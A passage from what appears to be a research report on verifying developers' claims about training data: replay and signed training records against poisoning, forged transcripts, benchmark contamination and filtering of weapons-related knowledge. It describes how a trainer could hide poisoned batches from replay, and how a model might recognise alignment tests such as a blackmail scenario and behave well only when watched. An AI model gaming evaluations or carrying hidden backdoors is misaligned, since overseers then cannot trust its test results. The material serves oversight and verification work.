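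On Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, comparing the final weights of each stretch of training stopped every manipulation when each stretch was one step long. With 400-step stretches, 31% of manipulations succeeded, and with 2,000-step stretches, all of them did. With only a memorisation test, 86% succeeded, the same as with no check. Su and colleagues' method checks whether differences in gradients, the calculated directions and sizes of the updates, fall within the range seen in honest replays on different GPUs. It stopped every manipulation even with 2,000-step stretches.

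They built the rival checks themselves, so the ranking deserves some caution, and the comparison covers only stretches that the verifier replays. Still, the weight comparison failed over long stretches, which casts doubt on the GPT-2 approach, where a segment was 1,000 steps. Ordinary testing would not have helped either. In a separate experiment that altered the answers to ten chosen inputs, Qwen's next-token prediction accuracy changed by only 0.024 percentage points.

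Another way to save money is to replay every step but only for part of the model. In *PoTS*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) recalculate the update to only the last layer or layers, where they found that backdoor training leaves a strong mark. This takes about a third as long as the training step, and they report that it detects poisoned examples the trainer has concealed when these make up 10% of a batch. Their models had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their batches had only 16,384 tokens. In a batch the size of GPT-2's, one poisoned document of 1,000 tokens would be 0.2%, so the result does not show that the method would catch a backdoor spread thinly through pretraining. The method would also add about a third to the cost of training, a large expense for a developer already spending hundreds of millions.

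### A signed record of every step

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) do the replay during the training run rather than afterward. A recording program runs alongside the training code on the developer's machines, and the outside verifier later checks its record without retraining anything.

At each training step, the program records a fingerprint of the weights before and after the update, a hash of the optimiser's state (the running totals that help determine the next update), and hashes of the data in the batch. It signs the record, links it to the previous one with a hash so that altering an old record would break the chain, and retires the signing key. Once these entries are fixed, the program draws a random number to decide whether to replay the step, so the developer cannot know in advance which steps it could safely falsify. In the experiments, the program replayed 1% of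 the steps.

Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the program first shrinks each matrix of weights by multiplying it by a fixed set of random vectors, then hashes the result to make the fingerprint. Some changes to the weights don't affect the fingerprint. However, Liu and Sharma prove that any such change must alter more than a minimum number of weights in each row it touches, so nobody can hide a change to just one or two weights.

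The verifier checks the signatures and confirms that each step begins where the previous one ended and that every replay matched its record. They also compute the finished model's fingerprint and look for it in the record. This ties the model to the run, which a published corpus alone cannot do.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as it would have without the system. When they added, removed or swapped training data in amounts comparable to known poisoning attacks, the system detected the change almost every time. They say it is the first such system to run at billion-parameter scale with practical overheads, though frontier models are still far larger.

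A verifier can also use the record to check whether a particular passage was in the data. The program stores a short code for every run of tokens of a chosen length, and the verifier computes the passage's codes and looks for a match. The search finds only exact matches. Unlike a developer's denial, a negative result is based on a record that is supposed to cover every step. Liu and Sharma say that when the training data is open, the system can expose both undeclared data and false claims to have withheld a text. When the developer has released only the weights, they say it can expose only undeclared data.

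All of this depends on whether the recording program produces an accurate record, even though it runs on a computer the developer controls. Liu and Sharma scrambled the program's code and assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour, extract its secrets or modify it undetected. It has not had a full professional security audit. They asked an AI coding agent to produce a convincing false record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. That is mildly reassuring, but a developer with a valuable model at stake could try for months. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust the program, but they are still much slower.

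The guarantee also doesn't cover how the run's starting weights were produced. If a company fine-tunes someone else's model, the record covers the fine-tuning data but not the data used to train the original model.

### How much a 1% replay rate catches

To see what random replay can do, suppose that the verifier can only catch a false step if the program replays it. At a 1% rate, each false step has a 99% chance of getting through, so the probability of catching at least one of *n* false steps is

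1 − 0.99^n

This is 1% for a single false step, just under 10% for ten, and about 92% for 250, and it reaches 95% for 299.

The chance of catching undeclared documents depends on how many training steps they falsify, not on how many documents there are. An insider who slipped one into each of 250 steps would probably be found out. But a GPT-2 batch had room for about 490 documents of 1,000 tokens, so all 250 would fit into one step, reducing the chance of detection to 1%. This would be a danger only if documents packed into one step could still plant a backdoor. Liu and Sharma spread their false data evenly through the run, so their near-perfect detection rates do not cover this case. Sampling the steps more cleverly would not help, because catching one false step in a random position with 95% probability means replaying 95% of the steps, which takes almost as much compute as training the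 model again.

In the worst case, the simple formula overstates the chance of catching a false update. If someone designs the update to leave the fingerprint unchanged, the guarantee depends on the replay comparing one randomly chosen weight. The proved chance of catching the step is then 1% multiplied by the share of weights that the update altered, which could be very small. Liu and Sharma tried to find harmful changes of this kind in a finished 100-million-parameter model and could not find any that left its ordinary behaviour undamaged, so the real chance is probably higher than the proved one.

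Replay also detects only lies about the training run. If an outsider planted the 250 documents on a website and the developer collected them unknowingly, the record is accurate and the verifier will find nothing wrong with it. Replay does assure the verifier that the poisoned documents are somewhere in the recorded data.

### The dispute over forged transcripts

A more radical objection to transcripts is that they can be forged. Many different batches of data could change a model's weights in almost the same way. In data forging, a developer takes a true transcript and replaces a batch containing a document it would rather not disclose with another batch that would have produced nearly the same update. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a model's owner could use a forged transcript to rebut the claim that a particular document was in the training data. A company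 could likewise use one to claim that it had removed someone's personal data from a model when it hadn't retrained the model.

Whether this works depends on how large a discrepancy the verifier accepts. The researchers who developed forging argued that the discrepancies it leaves look like ordinary rounding noise. Baluta and colleagues disagreed, arguing that a replay with the same hardware, software and seed should match exactly, so any discrepancy is a sign of cheating. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) thought it unrealistic to demand an exact match, because the verifier often lacks the original hardware. But they also noticed that the researchers who developed forging had not compared its errors with the noise that was supposed to hide them, so Suliman and colleagues measured both.

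Replacing a whole batch with forged data produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than the largest noise from honest computation in standard precision. Replacing a single document in a large batch produced smaller errors, but these varied widely during training, and a forger has to succeed every time the document appears. Suliman and colleagues concluded that an informed verifier would catch the existing attacks.

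Their evidence is weakest for large models, which matter most. The largest network they trained had 5.7 million parameters. Forging came closest to succeeding with bfloat16, a less precise number format that is common in large-model training. With it, swapping one document in a batch of 100 sometimes left an error no bigger than the noise from honest training. It is also difficult to decide how much error to tolerate. In one of their examples, a verifier who measures noise on their own GPU would set the limit at 10⁻⁸, but an honest developer who used a different GPU could show discrepancies of 10⁻⁶ and fail.

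A verifier does not have to win this argument about noise if the developer commits to the data early enough, because forging rewrites a transcript after the fact. Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the dataset, so swapping one document changes the order of all the others, and the forged transcript no longer fits the checkpoints. A record signed during training fixes each batch before anyone knows which documents the developer might want to hide. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving that a developer has removed data from a model, also includes defences against two published forging methods. The attack is mainly a reason to distrust transcripts that a developer assembles only after somebody asks for them.

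### What the model alone can show

Most verifiers will have no transcript. They may have the weights, or they may only be able to send the model text and see its output. They can use membership inference to try to tell from the model's behaviour whether a particular document was in its training data. In the simplest version, the verifier measures how well the model predicts the document and compares this with how well it predicts similar documents that it cannot have seen. An unusually good prediction suggests that the model was trained on the document.

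This rarely settles the question for a single document. The model may predict a passage well because it is a cliché, or because other pages quote it. The comparison also needs documents that are similar in every relevant way but that the model never trained on, and the verifier may not be able to identify these without the developer's help. The effect also fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues found it strongest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the segment containing the document, and an outsider with only the final model usually cannot test that checkpoint. If the model trained on a document only once, early in a long run, the effect may be too small to measure.

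A negative result is even weaker evidence than a positive one. Liu and Sharma note that methods of this kind can usually supply evidence only that a document was used, so they cannot confirm a claim that it was left out.

It is easier to check whether a model trained on a whole dataset than on a single document. Models tend to retain recent training data better than older data. Suppose a developer shuffled its documents at random and the verifier knows the resulting order. If the model predicts the later documents slightly better than the earlier ones, across many thousands of them, the most likely explanation is that it trained on this data in this order, because an unrelated model's predictions should not depend on the shuffle. Such a test can show that a model came from a particular training run even when the trace of each document is too faint to detect. However, the verifier must know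 the order, and the test cannot rule out that the model also trained on other data.

The supplier of a dataset can also prepare for the check. Chan and colleagues suggest planting secret pairs of inputs and answers in the data, so that a model trained on it would give the secret answer to the secret input. They are not sure that anyone can do this reliably without the developer detecting the pairs or the model getting worse. Even if it worked, a developer could also train the model on its own data, and the model would still give the secret answers.

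The last of Chan and colleagues' three checks is that the deployed model is the one the verifier examined. This is easiest when another company runs the model, because that company can compare a hash of the weights it receives with the hash the verifier approved, and refuse to run anything else. If the developer runs the model on its own machines, a verifier who has the approved weights can send unusual inputs to both the approved and deployed models and compare the probabilities they assign to possible next words. If only the developer has the weights, Chan and colleagues see little that a verifier can do. Developers also update deployed models often, and each update that involves new training requires a new check.

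## Checking whether test questions were in the training data

Contamination is the easiest of the four claims to test against the data, because the verifier already has the questions and can search for each one by computer. The verifier indexes the text, normalises it, looks for matches, decides how much matching text counts as contamination, and scores the model again without the flagged questions. The last and most expensive step is to retrain the model without the matching documents.

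### Searching for copies

A corpus is too large to scan in full for every question, so the verifier builds an index first. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on one machine. The index is 44% the size of the text, and searching it for a phrase usually takes seconds.

A verifier can also index the benchmark instead of the corpus, then scan the corpus once for matches. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *WirelessMathBench-XL*, checked 4,027 mathematics problems this way against 12.9 billion word sequences on a single workstation. An index of the corpus suits a verifier who expects to check new benchmarks later. An index of the benchmark is much smaller, and a developer can run it against a private corpus without showing anyone the data, although the verifier then has to trust the result.

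A verifier can also overestimate the evidence by counting copies of the same corpus as separate. Li and colleagues found that the scientific papers in two other well-known corpora were repackaged copies of the collection they had already searched, so finding no test questions in all three sets of papers would have been no stronger evidence than finding none in the first.

Normalising the text before matching removes differences that don't matter. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) convert everything to lower case and drop common words such as "the". They also ignore standard exam instructions and any sequence that appears in the benchmark's own practice questions, since a match on either doesn't show that a test question leaked. Xu and colleagues' tool doesn't normalise the text, so it misses copies with different capitalisation.

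The most common unit for matching is a run of 13 consecutive words. A 30-word question contains 18 such runs, one starting at each of its first 18 words. Li and colleagues show that shorter runs produce more false matches. Some of their problems came from papers written after the corpus was collected, so most matches had to be coincidences or shared phrasing. 64.5% of these problems matched something in the corpus when the runs were 8 words long, compared with 3.1% when they were 13 words long.

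Requiring a longer run of matching words reduces false matches but misses more edited copies. If someone changes only the 10th and 20th words of a 30-word question, no run of 13 unchanged words remains.

Researchers also disagree about how many matches are needed to flag contamination. Some flag a question after a single match, while Nguyen and colleagues flag a document only if it has at least three different matches that cover at least 0.1% of it. In *L20-Edu-135M*, a report on a small model trained on one GPU, Li (2026) used 13-word matches to find candidates, then removed 23 training examples using a 60% threshold on a second measure of overlap. Li describes the procedure as an engineering control, not proof of zero contamination.

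Xu and colleagues grade each question instead. They cut it into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, with a new piece starting at each word, and calculate

η = pieces found at least once in the corpus ÷ all pieces

A question is clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more. If a question yields 40 pieces and the corpus contains 34 of them, η is 34/40, or 85%, and the question is dirty. The pieces can come from different documents, so a question made of common phrases could count as dirty even if nobody had ever published it.

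### What the search found in 24 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues applied this measure to samples of up to 1,000 questions from each of 24 widely used benchmarks and found appreciable contamination in 12 of them. The table gives the percentage of dirty questions for seven of the benchmarks. The Pile and DCLM-baseline are datasets prepared for training language models, and Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages where many developers get their raw text.

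| Benchmark | The Pile (text to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Common Crawl (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
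| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

New benchmarks become contaminated as people discuss them. The AIME 2024 questions could not have been in text from 2022, but three of the 30 were on the web by January 2025. Some benchmark questions were originally taken from the web, while others spread through online quizzes or through blogs and papers that quoted them as examples.

The highest figure in the table, for reading comprehension, is also one of the least worrying. Xu and colleagues searched for the passage, which the model is given during the test anyway. Training on that passage helps a model less than training on a question and its answer.

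They also had an AI model sort the dirty questions by what the corpus contained. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, 10.9% appeared without the answer, and 1% were false matches. In the January 2025 crawl, 30.2% appeared without the answer. These results show what was available to developers, but not that a particular model learned from it.

### Scoring again, and training again

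Finding copies doesn't tell the verifier how much they helped the model. The simplest way to estimate this is to compare the score on the flagged questions with the score on the rest. Suppose 10% of a benchmark is contaminated, and the model answers 95% of those questions correctly but only 60% of the others. The developer would report

0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 60% = 63.5%

while the model's true score is 60%. The inflation is the contaminated share multiplied by the gap between the two scores, here 0.10 × 35, or 3.5 points. This assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard. If the flagged questions are famous ones that are easy anyway, part of the gap has nothing to do with contamination.

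When the verifier flags only a few questions, removing them can hardly change the score. Li and colleagues flagged 30 of their 800 test problems, and removing them moved every model's score by less than one point. A model that solves 92% of the unflagged problems would gain only 0.3 points from the other 30 if it had memorised them all. Li and colleagues therefore treat the result as a limit on how much the detected copies could have raised scores, and note that it does not cover paraphrases or leaked answers.

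Retraining gives more direct evidence. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) studied whether models score higher on benchmarks whose vocabulary resembles their training text. They built a filter that selects text with vocabulary similar to a benchmark's, and models trained on that text scored higher than models trained on randomly selected text. But the filter might just have selected documents that contained test questions.

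To find out, they first removed the flagged questions from the tests (161 of 36,934 for one of the corpora). The filter's advantage for a model with 1.34 billion parameters changed only slightly, from 4.13 to 4.16 points. Then, from the full corpus of 630 million documents, they deleted the roughly 800,000 (0.13%) that shared a 13-word run with any of 12 benchmarks. They selected data again from what was left and trained new models of the same size from scratch.

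| Training text | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the filter | 62.39% | 62.17% |
| Selected at random | 58.26% | 58.77% |

Both changes are within the ordinary variation between training runs, so word-for-word copies were not responsible for much of these models' accuracy or for most of the filter's advantage. The result may not apply to larger models, which can memorise more, or to benchmarks with more copies in the corpus. Nine of the 12 benchmarks had matches for fewer than 0.3% of their questions in every sample that Kim and colleagues examined.

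Few verifiers could afford this test for a frontier model. It also works only if the search found every overlap with the test questions. Kim and colleagues argue that a model cannot have memorised test questions that don't overlap with its training data, but their search would have missed paraphrased questions.

### The same question in other words

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists material that may remain after a developer deletes exact copies: reworded questions, fragments of solutions, discussion threads, and synthetic text from models that could already give the answers. Any of this material can help a model answer correctly, even if it shares no sequence of 13 words with the question.

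To find them, a verifier has to search by meaning. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) did this for Olmo 3, the fully open model described earlier. They searched all of its post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data. They converted each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. For each test question, they took 100 of the closest passages from each dataset, and an AI model judged whether learning to solve each one would be enough to solve the test question.

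They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces. They tried the standard filters on these duplicates, including those OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team have described. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

False matches may have inflated the CodeForces figure. A judge that wrongly accepts just 1% of unrelated passages has a 63% chance of accepting at least one among 100. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, which should have removed many such errors. For MBPP, about 40% of the close matches they sampled were duplicates, far too many for such errors to explain. The judge also missed some real duplicates, and nobody searched the other 99% of the pretraining data.

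Whether all of this should count as contamination is debatable, and depends on what the score is supposed to measure. One MBPP exercise asks for a program that flattens a nested list, and the matching training example is another program that does the same. A student who had learned this from a textbook would not have cheated. The duplicates are good training material if the score measures whether a model can write common programs, but they are a problem if a developer cites it as evidence of general reasoning.

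Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on duplicates of half a benchmark and measured accuracy on the other half. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, but not on a related benchmark. They call this shallow generalisation, because the model seems to have learned how to do this particular test. This evidence is limited, because the model scored close to chance on the related benchmark both before and after fine-tuning. Duplicates from MBPP also raised the score on a different programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like ordinary learning. On a set of logic puzzles, duplicates hardly helped, and in one version they lowered accuracy.

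In a further experiment with fewer duplicates, 500 of 10,000 training examples were reworded MuSR puzzles, four for each of 125 originals. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data, even on puzzles that had no duplicates in the training set. Spiesberger and colleagues based the rate of four duplicates per puzzle in 10,000 examples on what they had found for MBPP. But the Olmo data they searched contained no MuSR duplicates, so the result estimates the effect such contamination could have, not its actual effect on Olmo 3.

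These results make rescoring without the flagged questions less reliable. In the worked example, the 60% score on the remaining questions, which was meant to be the true score, is also too high if training on the contaminated 10% improved the model's answers to the rest.

Searching by meaning also takes a lot of computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end GPUs to process 260 gigabytes of text. At that rate, the 21.6 terabytes of K2-Horizon pretraining data would take about five and a half months on the same GPUs.

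### Contaminated safety tests

Contamination can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is. If a test measures a dangerous ability, such as knowledge of how to culture a pathogen, a model that has memorised the answers looks more dangerous, which leads to extra caution. If a test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, memorisation makes the model look safer, because it may have learned to refuse those exact requests while still helping with similar ones.

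A guardrail offers an example of the second kind. This is a separate, usually smaller model that screens what users send to an AI system and what the system replies. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, trained one on Russian and English text and then checked their own training data against the benchmarks they had used to score it. Four safety benchmarks overlapped with it:

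- 27.1% of a set of Russian prompt injections, which are messages designed to override a system's instructions
- 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, a general set of safe and harmful requests
- 10.0% of the attacks in S-Eval
- 3.2% of ToxicChat

The Russian overlap arose because the researchers had used the repository behind that test as a source of training data. The Aegis-2.0 overlap is more instructive because they had tried to prevent it, but for most of the corpus their filter deleted only exact copies of whole messages. A stricter rule would have removed too many harmless examples on the same topics, which the guardrail needed to learn to tell a question about pharmacology, for example, from a request for drugs.

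When Oblakov and colleagues scored the guardrail again without the S-Eval category that contained the overlap, the share of attacks it caught fell from 80.6% to 78.4%. Deleting the exact copies from Aegis-2.0 made almost no difference. On the Russian set, the guardrail had caught all but four of 4,417 attacks, so its score stayed at about 99.9% whatever they removed. They don't find this reassuring, because a model that gets nearly everything right will score about as well on almost any subset, and the remaining attacks came from the same source as the ones it was trained on.

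The same study shows that translation can hide nearly all of an overlap from a word search. The researchers also searched an English version of the prompt-injection set, translated from the same 4,417 originals, and found an overlap of 0.07%, compared with 27.1% for the Russian version. A verifier who saw only the English figure would have declared the English test clean, although the guardrail had trained on many of the same attacks in Russian.

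They put known test items through the search, both whole and with a fifth of the text cut off, to confirm that it could find them. This step is worth copying, because a finding of no contamination means little unless the search has been shown to detect it. But outsiders cannot repeat the check, because the training data, test sets and evaluation code all remain private.

### Descriptions of tests in the training data

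A model can also learn about an alignment test without seeing its questions. Papers and news reports have described the blackmail scenario mentioned earlier in some detail, and a model trained on them could learn that researchers invent an engineer with a secret and then watch what the AI does. In a later test, the model might recognise the set-up and behave well because it expects to be watched, or it might copy the blackmail it read about. Kutasov and colleagues found that stories about well-behaved AIs changed how Claude acted, which makes imitation plausible too.

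A search of the training data could show that it contains descriptions of a test. The verifier would search for distinctive details, such as the names of a fictional company and its staff, and then search by meaning for accounts that leave the names out. Some test makers put a canary in their files, a unique random string that lets developers find and delete copies. The canary doesn't help them find descriptions, because a journalist writing about the test has no reason to include it.

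It is much harder to show that the training data contains no descriptions of a test than to show that it contains no questions from a list. A description has no fixed wording, and it can be spread across a news story, a forum argument and a piece of fiction, none of which describes the whole test. A verifier would also have to decide when general writing about deceptive AI counts as a description of a particular test.

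Finding a description of a test scenario in the training data would not show that it had affected the model. To check for an effect, the verifier would need to compare the model with a copy trained without the descriptions, or write a new scenario that presents the same temptation in an unfamiliar setting. If the model behaves well in the published scenario but badly in the new one, it has probably learned something about the test. A model that behaves well in both may be trustworthy, or it may have recognised both as tests.

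### What outsiders can tell without the data

A verifier without access to the training data can search public text for test questions. Xu and colleagues offer a website for searching the corpora they indexed and a bulletin that tracks how contaminated each benchmark is. If half of a benchmark was on the web before a developer last collected data, a developer who claims that none of it reached the model needs a good explanation, such as a well-documented filter.

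The verifier can also test the model itself, either by giving it the first half of a question and checking whether it completes the rest word for word, or by using membership inference to look for signs that the question was in its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that such tests usually depend on exact wording, so they are unlikely to detect paraphrased questions.

Outsiders can also compare scores to look for signs that a model was trained on test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field next to each main one. If a new model improves greatly on the main benchmark but not at all on the second, it has probably learned the test rather than the subject. The model must do clearly better than guessing on the second benchmark, and it did not on the one they paired with MuSR. A verifier can also write new questions of the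 same kind and difficulty and see whether the score drops. Both methods can raise a suspicion, but neither can identify the documents responsible, and a developer can always answer that the new questions were harder.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data and found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word. The Olmo team had filtered its data to remove test questions and had reported a ZebraLogic score. It has since corrected the error. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since they could find the problem only because the team had published the data. The risk of such embarrassment gives developers one more reason to keep their data private.

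## Checking whether dangerous knowledge was left out

A verifier checking training data for test questions starts with a list of them, but nobody has a complete list of the documents that would help someone build a weapon, and experts may disagree about which documents belong on it. So when a developer claims that its model cannot help with biological weapons because it filtered such material out of the training data, the verifier has to check both how the developer defined that material and how accurately the filter applied the definition.

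Developers seldom publish enough for either check. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues noted in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data, but none had said precisely what it removed, how much, how, or how it measured success. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a little more specific. Beam's developers filtered out sexual content and some kinds of personal data, and they plan to add detectors for individual harms later. A reader who saw only the phrase "filtering for harmful content" might have assumed that the filter already covered weapons.

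### How a filter decides

O'Brien and colleagues built one of the best-documented filters. It targeted biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, so they could publish most of their method.

The first stage checks each document against a list of keywords. To make the list, an AI model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the target subjects, and the researchers kept the 6,178 terms that were much more common in those papers than in general biology. The filter keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms without examining it further. About 92% of the pretraining corpus passed at this stage.

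In the second stage, a classifier scores each remaining document from 0 to 1, and the filter removes those that score above a threshold. The classifier scores long documents in pieces, and the filter removes the whole document if any piece scores above the threshold. Because the classifier processes only a small part of the corpus, the whole procedure added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

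The choice of threshold greatly affects how much data the filter removes. In the later, more selective stage of pretraining, the keyword list alone removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0% at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.0% at a threshold of 0.5. A developer could truthfully describe any of these as filtering out dangerous biology.

In tests, the keyword list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were real targets. On ordinary web text it was probably much less precise. It flagged 8.4% of the main pretraining corpus, and the classifier, at a threshold of 0.5, confirmed only about a ninth of those documents. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) explains that keywords are imprecise because dangerous and harmless science share vocabulary, concepts and chains of cause and effect.

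The 98% figure also calls for caution, because most of the target documents in the test came from the same collection of papers as the keywords or were machine-made rewrites of those papers. Instructions written in forum slang, or in a language other than English, might contain none of the listed terms, so the classifier would never be run on them.

### Measuring what the filter missed

Suppose a raw corpus contains one million hazardous documents and the filter catches 99% of them, leaving 10,000. How much this matters depends on how much the documents repeat each other. If they describe 1,000 procedures, with 1,000 documents on each, and the filter misses documents at random, an average of ten documents on each procedure will remain. The chance that the filter removes every document on a given procedure is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The training data would contain far fewer descriptions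 of each procedure, and the model might not learn it, but the developer could not claim that the knowledge was absent from the data.

Real filters tend to miss documents in a particular language, file format or style of writing rather than at random, so one procedure might survive in hundreds of documents while another disappears. A filter can therefore perform well on average and still remove almost nothing on one subject.

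To estimate the share that a filter catches, the verifier needs samples of both the removed documents and the kept ones:

share caught = hazardous documents removed ÷ (hazardous documents removed + hazardous documents kept)

The kept documents are harder to check. If the final corpus has a billion documents, 10,000 hazardous ones make up one in 100,000, and the verifier would have to read about 300,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding even one. Sampling just below the filter's threshold takes less reading, because hazardous documents that the filter narrowly missed are concentrated there. Suppose that 6,000 of the 10,000 are among the five million highest-scoring documents that the filter kept. Reading 2,500 random documents from that group gives the same 95% chance. The estimate would still be rough. If three of the 2,500 were hazardous, the best estimate for the group would be 6,000,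 but anything from about 1,200 to 17,500 would be plausible.

The other 4,000 scored low or never reached the classifier, so sampling near the threshold will not find them. To find them, the verifier can run an independent classifier over all the kept data and ask experts to read what it flags. This works only if the second classifier misses different kinds of documents than the first, so different people should build it from different examples. The verifier can also mix known hazardous documents, including translated and reworded versions, into a copy of the raw data and count how many the developer's filter catches.

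Test documents should be real where possible. Chen and colleagues had no labelled examples, so they used an AI model to write harmful and harmless documents. Their best classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on these, on a measure that combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flags that are correct. A lighter classifier, which needs less computation, scored 0.94. But when they filtered real pretraining data with the lighter classifier and then the best one, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than a model trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the lighter classifier alone worked better. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

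### What filtering does to language models

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. They compared the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so a model can do well without knowing much. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also used a second version of the test, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others.

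| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the models rated each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, they beat guessing by more than half as much as the unfiltered model did, which could reflect surviving knowledge or skill at eliminating wrong answers. Filtering hardly changed the models' general abilities.

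The filter may have been unusually well matched to the test, because O'Brien and colleagues built it from a collection that included papers the question writers had used. A verifier would learn more from questions based on unrelated sources.

The 33% reduction reported by Chen and colleagues is weaker evidence than it sounds. It counts only accuracy above the 25% that guessing would score, and total accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Even the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, so the result may not carry over to a model that scores well on the subject.

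Later experiments tested a wider range of model sizes and the effect of filtering errors. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their preferred method hides individual medical words and phrases instead of removing whole documents. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was much less effective, and the corresponding fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

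When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but then the filter removes more of the useful text.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tested a more extreme failure. The researchers filtered out virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, but labelled only half of the training data, so the filter let through everything in the other half. On these subjects, the filtered model performed as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training, so removing half of the hazardous material had far less than half of the intended effect.

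Roland and colleagues also found that, with complete labels, filtering became more effective as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. This trend may not continue in larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. They point out that GPT-2 learned some basic French from an English corpus that contained only stray French phrases.

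### What filtering does to biological models

Some AI models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. When their weights are public, the usual safeguard is to filter dangerous sequences out of the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) reports that the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms, and that the developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. These claims are easier to check than claims about text because public databases record which organism a sequence comes from.

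The effect of leaving data out is harder to establish. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested a version of Evo 2 before and after fine-tuning it on the kind of sequences its developers had excluded. In some cases the model quickly recovered the missing knowledge, including for related species. Even before fine-tuning, a simple statistical tool could extract some relevant information from the model's internal calculations. The paper concluded that current filtering "may not be particularly effective".

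Such tests lack an unfiltered copy of the same model, so they cannot show how much the filter reduced its abilities. Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The loss was greater in larger models. However, in the largest model they examined by virus family, one family accounted for about 78% of the loss in sequence prediction. A verifier who saw only the average could easily overestimate the effect on the other families.

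Fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing sequences then restored their performance to the level of the unfiltered models at every size. Even the largest model needed less than $80 of computing time.

### From clean data to a missing ability

If the training data passes the checks, the verifier can conclude that the model learned little or nothing directly from hazardous documents of the kinds the checks could recognise. The model may still acquire dangerous abilities in other ways.

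A model may build dangerous knowledge from harmless parts, as in the earlier example of the lock. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of only non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. This closed 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, and 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral tests. The filtered model still did worse than an unfiltered one given the same extra training, so the filter had a lasting effect, but the model regained much of the lost ability without any forbidden data.

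A user or a search tool may also give a model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The researchers point out that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model, so the model may add little. This is a good argument if the documents are just hard to find, but it is less convincing if the user would struggle to understand and combine them, because a capable model could do that for an untrained user.

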